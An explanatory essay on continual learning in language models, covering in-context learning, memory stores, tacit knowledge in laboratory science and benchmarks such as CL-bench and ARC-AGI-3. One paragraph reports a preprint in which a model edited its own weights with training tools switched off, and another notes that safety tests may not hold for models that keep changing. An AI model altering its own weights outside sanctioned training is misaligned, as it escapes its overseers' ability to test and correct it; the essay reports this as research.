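# Continual learning and whether AI systems can acquire new research techniques

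## How language models learn, and what stops at deployment

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping the abilities one already had. People routinely learn this way. For example, a chemist gets better at a difficult synthesis between her tenth and fortieth attempts, and she still remembers her algebra. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training that ends before the developer releases them. Conversations with a released model don't change it, though the developer may later train a successor, perhaps partly on records of how people used the first release.

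### Training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives a toy example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the model has only three words to choose from. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.66, "ball" 0.24 and "car" 0.10. Whatever the model has learned about dogs is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, rather than stored in a separate list of facts.

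The weights start out random, and pretraining gives them most of their content. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, list books, websites and academic papers among the usual sources of text, and Krishnamurthy puts the total at between 1 and 20 trillion tokens. At each position in that text the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next, and computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the sentence about the dog goes on with "cat", the penalty is about 0.4. If it goes on with "car", the penalty is about 2.3. For a passage of T tokens the average penalty is

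L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t. The program works out, for every weight, which direction of change would make L smaller, and moves the weight a tiny step that way. It then repeats this over the whole collection of text.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of instructions with good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training program raises the probability of the answers that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank competing answers, and a second network trained to predict those rankings supplies the scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary program scores the answers by running a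 test on the model's code or comparing a number with the known solution. Krishnamurthy writes both methods as the same problem, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the distance between the new model's output probabilities and those of a reference copy. Without the second term, training for reward can move the model away from what it learned in pretraining. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference copy.

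Reinforcement learning is the training stage that looks most like learning on the job, because the model attempts a task and its weights change according to the result. But it happens before release, on tasks the developer has chosen.

### Deployment

Once the model is in use, it repeats the same prediction for each new token. It reads the text in its context window, draws the next token from the resulting probabilities and adds that token to the text. Krishnamurthy gives a typical window as about 100,000 tokens, while Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic account from early 2026, mentions several models with one or two million. Each step uses the model's weights without changing them, so differences between answers come only from the text in the window and the randomness of the draw.

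Developers freeze the weights partly because updating them continually is costly and complex, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper describing an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools as well as writing text). Another reason is safety. If every piece of user feedback altered the model, as Transformer points out, hostile users could train it into racism, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at the Davos meeting in early 2026 that safety tests run before release may no longer hold for a model that has kept changing since. So providers update their models centrally, at intervals that Krishnamurthy puts at weeks to months. Between updates, each model is what *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) calls a snapshot of the world at the time of training.

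Some experimental methods do adjust a model's weights while it reads an input, though some of these discard the adjustment before the next input. In November 2026, a group from six American universities reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights in a workspace with the training tools switched off. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

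### What happens to one correction

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), gives an everyday example. He was writing an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph, and its first few suggestions were bad. He rewrote a paragraph himself, pasted it in and told the model that this was what he had wanted. The next suggestion was good.

His paragraph had become part of the text in the context window, and every later token depended on it, just as the word "chased" helped to make "cat" likely. The model's weights had not changed. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task better because of examples or information in the window. For the rest of that session, the model can seem very much like a colleague who has taken a hint.

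The improvement is lost when the session ends. A new session doesn't include the rewritten paragraph, so Patel has to explain his taste again. The same happens to agents at work. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) describes an agent that resolves a difficult request today and starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow. The company has an interest in this problem, as its name indicates, but the description follows directly from frozen weights.

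A correction can also be lost before the session ends. When the context window fills up, the surrounding software may replace older text with a summary. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. Krishnamurthy distinguishes this from forgetting in the technical sense, since text that drops out of the window no longer influences the model but the weights are unchanged.

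The correction can affect later chats in two ways. The application can save it to a database and put it back into the context window next time, which is how chatbots appear to remember their users. Or the developer can collect the session and train a later model on it. Praising or scolding the model during a chat does not by itself cause either. Even if the developer does train on the session, it is far from clear that one writer's preference about paragraphs would noticeably change the model.

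### Where learning can be kept

A system can keep what it has worked out in the context window, in a memory store (notes, files or a database outside the model) or in the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods led from UC Berkeley, groups the methods in nearly the same way, by whether they change context, parameters (another word for weights) or memory and state. These categories overlap a little. For example, the paper counts a file of advice that software adds to the start of every task as context, although the file is stored on disk between tasks.

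The context window is the quickest place to add new information, because a user only has to type it in. But the window holds a limited amount of text, and the model has to process that text again each time it is reused. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* that this repeated computation grows with the length of the text.

A memory store lasts and can be as large as the budget allows, but it has no direct effect on the model. *Memento-Skills* notes that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. The system in that paper keeps a library of skills. It fetches one that seems relevant, uses it to carry out the task, and revises the library based on the result. A stored note therefore helps only when the software finds it at the right moment and the model can act well on what it reads. Patel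 illustrates the second condition with the saxophone, which no child learns to play from written instructions, however good the notes left by the previous pupil's teacher.

A model can use knowledge stored in its weights in every session, without looking it up or taking up space in the context window. Adding that knowledge is difficult because training requires computing power and suitable data, and training on new material can damage what the weights already held. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set alongside them. Huang and colleagues survey a wider range of such additions, some made before deployment and some during it, so "the weights" can mean the original network or a removable part.

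A model may give a much better answer if it thinks for longer and searches through many possible answers first. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from learning because it usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

### Two definitions

For most of its history, "continual learning" meant learning task B without forgetting task A, which is narrower than getting better with experience. In the formal version given by Hou and colleagues, tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data. At step k the learner trains on task k, with little or no access to earlier data, and tries to keep the sum of its expected losses on all k tasks low. Hou and colleagues add that this classical work assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights store the result, and that gradient steps (the small weight adjustments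 used in pretraining) produce it.

The newer definition, from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, drops all of that and defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. Sometimes a model meets an unfamiliar kind of work, which is close to the old problem. At other times the work is familiar but the facts have changed, so keeping the earlier answer is a mistake. The paper tests how models handle changed facts by taking four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and checking whether a model can revise the facts that changed and leave the others alone. It calls a failure to revise "catastrophic memorizing". *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader definition that counts any improvement through sequential experience, whether it comes from the context window or from a dedicated memory system.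 It measures gain, which is the system's score with its earlier experience minus its score without it.

On the older definition, a model with a notes file does not learn continually, however much its work improves, because its weights have not changed. Transformer takes roughly this view, and holds that such a model cannot actually learn from its mistakes. On the newer definition, the model learns continually if its work improves. The newer definition seems better for judging an AI's ability to do research, since someone who wants a working experiment has little reason to care where the know-how is stored. It leaves open whether a notes file can hold the same know-how as a trained network, which only experiments can settle.

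Both definitions involve a tension between stability, which is keeping what one has learned, and plasticity, which is being able to learn what is new. A lookup table is perfectly stable, because adding an entry disturbs no other entry, but it cannot answer a question that nobody has entered. A neural network can generalise to new questions, but for much the same reason, new learning can disturb old learning. Researchers usually measure this damage as backward transfer. For each earlier task, they take accuracy at the end of the whole sequence of tasks, subtract accuracy just after training on that task, and average the differences. A negative average means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how well earlier tasks prepare the learner for a later one. It is the accuracy on the later task just before training on it, minus the starting model's accuracy on the same task.

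The tension between learning new things and keeping old ones also arises when a model's weights stay fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. Accuracy on the financial questions rose by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Another method, SDFT, which trains the weights while pulling the model toward its own earlier outputs, finished at or above the starting level on all three. But methods of that type struggled to replace outdated facts, seemingly because whatever preserves old abilities also preserves old errors. The effects may differ in size in much larger models, but the pattern is what one would expect.

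### From small networks to a dispute about AI progress

The concern with stability is much older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the addition facts involving one, then those involving two, and after a single round of the new sums it could no longer answer the old ones. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, notes that these two papers are generally credited with drawing attention to the problem, and "catastrophic forgetting" became its standard name. Some work had other aims, such as Ring's early research on learners that master easy tasks before harder ones, but the field focused mainly on remedies for forgetting for decades, and the problem remained unsolved. *Continual Learning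 and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still found that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to add skills without losing others. By then, the success of large pretrained models had raised the question of whether continual learning was still needed. On 2 June 2025, Patel argued that it was in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds). He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and what had been a specialist topic became central to the question of how fast AI would advance.

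Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that a special solution was needed, and expected larger systems to achieve something indistinguishable from human learning without one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress but agreed that a key question was how far progress depended on some form of continual learning. Applied to science, Patel's worry becomes the testable claim that an AI system cannot match a human researcher who keeps learning for years unless it also keeps learning after deployment.

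## What learning a research technique involves

Researchers learn facts, procedures and techniques over years of work, and an AI system may find some of these harder to acquire than others. A fact is a piece of information that can be stated, such as the melting point of tin. A procedure is a sequence of steps that a person can follow without knowing why it works, such as the instructions for assembling a wardrobe. A research technique is a repeatable way of getting a research result, and mastering one includes being able to judge when it applies and how it fails. A chemist who has made a difficult compound forty times uses the same recipe as a beginner, but she also notices when the mixture turns slightly the wrong colour and has a good idea which ingredient caused it.

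A model with frozen weights can take in facts and procedures through its context window, at least for one session. So the claim that AI needs continual learning to match a human researcher seems most plausible for techniques.

### An invented example

Suppose a group wants to know what the different parts of a language model do. Its test sentences all resemble "Anna met Tom at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to", which the model should continue with "Anna". While the model reads a sentence, the group overwrites the output of one part with the average output that the same part gives, at the same position, in a set of other sentences (the reference sentences). The score of the part is

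s = L(overwritten) − L(intact)

where L is the pretraining penalty for the word that should come next. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.74 normally and 0.15 with the part overwritten, the penalty rises from 0.3 to 1.9 and the part scores 1.6. The group averages this over a few hundred sentences.

Researchers already use methods much like this one. In the example, the group has added its own refinements and published nothing, so the refinements cannot be in any model's pretraining data.

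The formula and the steps fit on a page, but the group spent months getting scores that turned out to be misleading. At first it used newspaper text for the reference sentences. Overwriting a part then also erased the information that the sentence was about two people, so parts that encoded only this got high scores and seemed to encode who had the ticket. The reference sentences needed the same structure as the test sentences but different names. The group also learned to distrust scores near zero, because when a part is overwritten, another sometimes takes over its job and the model still answers correctly.

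### Tests of increasing difficulty

A newcomer to the group could show what she has learned by describing the method, carrying it out with the page at hand, doing so later from memory, diagnosing a failure, adapting the method to a new problem, and judging when not to use it.

After reading the page, she can easily describe the method and explain that a high score means the part matters for getting the name right. She could do this without ever having run a model, so a correct description is weak evidence that she could get a result. She then carries out the method by following the page, using the same model and sentences, and gets 1.6, as the group did. This takes some programming skill, but the page already specifies every choice.

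A month later the group asks her to score another fifty parts, this time without the page of instructions. She should be allowed to use her own notes, since skilled researchers keep notebooks. For an AI system, the equivalent is a new session in which nobody supplies the instructions again, though the system may have kept them in its weights or in a memory store.

A newcomer also has to diagnose unexpected results, such as a score of 0.02 for a part that looked important in other experiments. The part may be idle, another part may be compensating for it, or her code may contain a mistake, and the page mentions none of these possibilities. An experienced member of the group would overwrite the two suspect parts together, because he has seen the problem before and the check takes ten minutes, whereas the newcomer may spend a week reading her code.

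To adapt the method, she has to know the reasons for its settings. Suppose the group wants to find out how the model adds numbers. Remembering only that the reference sentences should contain other names won't help her, because sums contain no names. She needs to understand that the reference sentences should differ from the test sentences in the information under study and as little else as possible. She will then choose sums of the same length with different digits.

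Finally, a colleague asks her which part makes the model polite. Politeness probably depends on many parts that each contribute a little, so overwriting them one at a time would produce a table of small numbers that someone might mistake for a finding. She ought to say that the method doesn't suit the question. This judgement is the hardest to grade, because when she rightly declines to use the method, there is no result to check.

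The order is only approximate. Some people who diagnose faults very well are very bad at describing what they do. A learner can also pass a diagnosis test from memory if it has seen the same fault before, so an examiner has to plant faults it hasn't seen.

### Knowledge that stays off the page

A longer written description may not always be enough to teach a technique, because people can have skills they can't fully explain. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that he could ride a bicycle without being able to tell how he kept his balance. A cyclist may even have an entirely wrong theory of balance and still ride. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in *The Tacit Dimension* he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

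The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *The TEA Set* (1974) that algebra and programming, like bodily skills such as cycling, can't be fully taught through explicit rules. A teacher can tell a pupil to move all the x terms to one side of an equation, but the pupil must already know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and that it may stand for something else in the next problem. Anyone who tried to list all such rules would end up listing every past use of x, and the list still wouldn't settle how to use it next time.

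Collins backed the argument with a study of physicists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of five North American laboratories, and traced where each had got its information. It was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, because its laser had to work.

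None of the people interviewed had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Twice, people tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

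Visits often failed too, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says that a physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

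The study doesn't show that the knowledge was impossible to write down, because the laboratories were competing and had reason to withhold it. One scientist admitted to telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always gave enough detail to prove it had built the laser, but never enough for others to build one. Collins also acknowledged that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge.

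Concealment matters less in a later case, at least after the two sides began visiting each other. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows Western attempts to repeat a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, made at Moscow State University. A crystal's Q is higher the longer it keeps vibrating after being set ringing. The Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million, but for about twenty years nobody elsewhere got much above 50 million.

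A team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the team tried 20 ways of suspending it without getting above about 20 million. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. One of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the team had kept the skill after Checkhov left.

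Much of what the Glasgow team learned was mundane. The crystal hangs from a thread in a vacuum chamber, and any energy that leaks into the thread lowers the reading. Checkhov used fine silk where the team had used steel wire, and he kept it as short as possible. The Moscow group's book mentioned pork fat as a grease, but judging the amount took experience, and Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear. He pumped out the chamber for half as long as the team did, which left time for more attempts. He also kept adjusting the apparatus for days after the team would have accepted the value.

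Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass between scientists in this way. Someone may conceal a trick, or have no room to describe it in a journal. The expert and the learner may focus on different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't think to ask. Some things, like the right amount of grease, have to be seen or felt. An expert may have a habit without realising that it matters. People can also do some things, such as form a grammatical sentence, without knowing how they do them. Only this last kind of knowledge might be impossible to put into words even in principle, and even that is disputed. Collins found no sign that this kind of knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow.

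The invented group could easily have a habit of this sort. Say its first program happened to use only names that each take up a single token, and every later program copied the list. Nobody knows that the method depends on this, so nobody warns the newcomer when she adds "Bartholomew", which takes up several tokens. The longer name shifts every later word in the sentence, so the averages no longer line up and her scores make no sense.

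This is moderately encouraging for AI. Someone could have written down much of the missing knowledge in these cases after discovering that it mattered, and a learner can sometimes discover it without a teacher. An Australian group reported repeating the sapphire result independently in July 1999, using tungsten wire. An AI system could find out that long names spoil the averages by running experiments and noticing which ones go wrong, though the greased thread would be harder to discover.

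### The cost of learning and of moving

Personal contact spreads a technique, but each person still has to learn it. The economist Benjamin Jones observes that people can hand over a machine or a patent at once, while everyone is born with little knowledge and absorbs more at a limited rate. If the stock of knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), Jones looked for signs of this in American patents, using the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

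Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to change technical field between one patent and the next, by about 6% per decade. The average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field, while average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

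Jones explains this with a model in which a person who enters a field learns an amount b × D, where D is the depth of knowledge in the field and b is the breadth of the person's expertise. The cost of training rises with b × D. If D doubles and training takes no longer than before, b has to halve. People in deeper fields therefore learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

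These figures are indirect, because a first patent shows only roughly when training ended and could come later for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn. Jones counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which limits how far the averages could differ, though he reports much the same pattern with other age ranges. If the trend is real, it leaves innovators less time for productive work, and *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that the productive span of their lives is narrowing.

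Experience also transfers imperfectly between research areas. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents. For papers, they measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier work. The new work tended to have less impact the further the researcher had moved, and this "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into new areas, so it is less likely to come only from weaker researchers moving more often. However, citations measure how others receive a paper, and a newcomer may lack an audience as well as skill.

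People learn slowly and lose a good deal of knowledge in the process. When the Glasgow team told Checkhov about their failures with the crystal he had left them, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that its Q was lower than he had said. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, couldn't find out why the copy failed, and gave up. Polanyi thought that an art nobody practised for a generation would be lost altogether. An artificial learner could have a far from perfect memory and still do as well as people do.

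### What an artificial learner would need

The tests and the human cases suggest six requirements for an AI system that is to acquire techniques and go on using them.

- It has to learn from few cases. The group's months of work may have produced only a few dozen informative failures, and there is no large collection of examples to train on.
- It has to retain what it learns, so that next month it doesn't repeat the mistake with the newspaper text.
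- It has to revise stale beliefs. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes had learned that they needed accurate machining, and would have done better to drop the idea. The invented group's rules may likewise stop working when a new model is built differently.
- It has to transfer what it knows to related problems, as in the move from names to sums. The pivot penalty suggests that experienced people find this difficult too, so the fair question is how quickly performance falls with distance.
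- It has to choose what to learn. Nobody can follow up every odd result, and persistence pays only if success is possible. The Glasgow team kept going through months of failure because a week with the Russians had convinced them that the high values were real. Collins proposes that papers should state how many runs a result took, which would help others decide when to give up.
- It has to stay testable as it changes. Other people need to be able to check, after each round of learning, what the system can now do, what it has lost and whether it is still safe to use.

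Retaining lessons and revising stale ones can conflict, which is the tension between stability and plasticity again.

Testing may be harder for the invented technique than it was for the laser or the sapphire. It was clear whether the laser worked, and most errors in the sapphire experiment lowered the reading, so a high value was good evidence of skill. But nobody knows beforehand what a given part of a language model does, and a misleading score looks the same as a correct one. Collins calls a version of this problem the experimenters' regress, in which scientists who disagree about the right answer can't use it to decide who did the experiment properly. The group could partly avoid the problem by building a small network whose parts have known jobs and checking whether the learner identifies them. Passing that test would be good evidence that the learner can carry out the method, though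 a large model might still produce misleading results in ways that the small one could not.

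## Learning a technique from text in the context window

Suppose the invented group pastes its page of instructions and its notes on everything that went wrong into a model's context window. These refinements were not in the model's training data, and its weights do not change as it processes the text. If the model runs the method better than before, the improvement has to come from attention, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens.

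### How attention works

A language model consists of several dozen layers, each working on the output of the one below. In every layer, each token has a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about it so far. The attention step multiplies this list by three sets of weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. The model stores the key and value of every token it reads. It uses the query immediately to measure how relevant each earlier token is to the current one.

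To do this, it multiplies the query q by a stored key k, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is large if the two lists are similar. The model divides each total by the square root of d, the length of the lists, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The output is Σ aᵢvᵢ, a sum of the stored values weighted by each token's relevance. The layer adds this sum to the current token's own numbers and passes the result on.

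Suppose the group's notes define a "ghost" as a part that scores near zero because another part takes over its job. The sentence "Part 14 is a ghost, so next we should overwrite" appears fifty pages later. When the model reaches "ghost", it compares the query for that word with the stored keys. Suppose the end of the definition matches with a strength of 3, the word "score" elsewhere with 1, and the word "newspaper" with 0. If these were the only earlier tokens, their shares would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Most of the mixture then comes from the end of the definition, where lower layers have already combined the meaning of the whole phrase. The model can now give a high probability to a continuation about overwriting two parts together, whereas without the definition in the window, the same weights would have interpreted "ghost" as a spirit.

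Real models make many such comparisons in parallel in each layer, and researchers call each one a head. Training fixed the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so a model can only use relations between pieces of text that training prepared it to detect. This limit is loose because pretraining text is full of definitions, worked examples and corrections, and a model that has learned to use these in general can use new ones. Pretraining text probably contains far less about how an experienced person becomes suspicious of a score of 0.02.

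### Storing a year of research

The model keeps the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. For each token they take up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head size is the length of each list. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number that makes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for a token that would take up a few bytes as plain text. A million tokens need 328 GB, which is more than twice the size of the model's weights.

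How much text a year of research produces depends on what one counts. The rough estimates below assume 230 working days and four tokens for every three words.

| Record of one year | Assumption | Tokens | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's notebook | 1,000 words a day | 0.3 million | 100 GB |
| Everything she reads | 3 hours a day at 250 words a minute | 14 million | 4.5 TB |
| Everything one AI agent writes | 50 tokens a second, all year round | 1.6 billion | 517 TB |

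A window of one or two million tokens can hold several years of the notebook, but not a year of the reading. None of these records includes what she sees and feels at the bench, such as the right amount of grease on a thread. Computation also grows faster than storage as the text gets longer. The model compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

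Newer designs need less storage. Llama already reduces it by having 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the total. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model, which stores a compressed form of the keys and values, needed 93.3% less space for them than the company's previous large model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) replaces ordinary attention in three out of four layers with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads, which cuts storage by up to 75%. On the figures above, a 75% cut would bring a million tokens down to about 82 GB. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, so as the text gets longer, the model has to overwrite some of what it read earlier.

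### Kalamang from one grammar book

The best-known early test of learning something new from a long text used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost nothing in Kalamang is on the web, so models could not have learned it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models material from a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a collection of translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct version. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole grammar at once, translated into Kalamang about as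 well as that person.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's example sentences from its explanations in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on example sentences, without the grammar book, did about as well. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

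If techniques work the same way, the group should paste in its worked cases as well as its page of explanation. The cases would help a model repeat the method on similar sentences, but they might not help much with the move from names to sums, where the learner has no example to imitate and needs the reason for a rule. These models were from 2024, though, and later ones may use explanations better.

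### CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, covers a wider range of material. It tested ten models on 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 texts. Experts invented material, altered real material or chose something obscure so that models couldn't rely on pretraining for the answers. The texts include the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language and the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. They average about 10,400 tokens, so most fill only a small part of a modern context window.

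The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Without the texts, the one model tested solved less than 1%. So the models learned from the texts, but seldom learned enough to complete a task.

The grading is strict, which makes the scores look worse. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 independent criteria would solve only about 24% of such tasks. The criteria are surely not independent, but the calculation still illustrates how a model could score 24% while getting most details right. About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers also broke an instruction about format, which has little to do with learning. But one wrong detail can ruin an experiment, so the strict standard isn't unreasonable for research. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, although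 its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time.

The differences between kinds of task are more informative. GPT-5.1 solved 23.8% of the tasks that required following a new procedure. It solved 18.1% of those that required finding a pattern in data or reasoning inside a simulation, where the average for all models fell to about 11%. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying written regulations, but most did much worse at advising on a legal dispute, where they had to decide which facts and principles mattered. This roughly fits the newcomer's tests, in which carrying out a method with the text at hand comes well before judging when to use it.

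Gemini 3 Pro partly succeeded at one of the drone tasks, correctly looking up a fact in the manual but failing to assemble a procedure from it. A user demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and told the model to use a function that would bypass the safety checks. The model found that the manual contained no such function and refused to use it. But its proposed alternative left out the mandatory airspace request, which the manual also described, and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

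More thinking helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) compared twelve methods meant to help models use the texts in CL-bench, and found limited gains over supplying the full text. The paper also traced about 17,500 requirements to their source. Of these, 71.6% were stated outright in the task or the text and only 0.4% could not be derived from either, so most of what the models missed was in the material they were given.

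Dou and colleagues found that every model they examined for the effect of input length solved fewer tasks as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. This may be because the longer texts came with harder tasks. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, avoids this problem by hiding one relevant sentence in varying amounts of filler and asking a question that shares no key words with that sentence. GPT-4o answered 99.3% correctly with short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell further. GPT-4o is an old model, and the ten models in CL-bench date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

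### ARC-AGI-3

In CL-bench someone has already written the new knowledge down, whereas a researcher often has to find it by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple version of that task, a set of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few buttons and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets what a button did on level 2 will struggle on level 5.

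The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number used by a roughly typical person among those who finished the level. (There is a cap for players who are much faster than people.) If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. The average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate.

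When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next releases scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. In September, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

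ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which also keeps the private reasoning the model produces before each reply and condenses the history when it gets long. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% came from a slightly lower setting. The better runs also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

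OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised the score to 38.3%.

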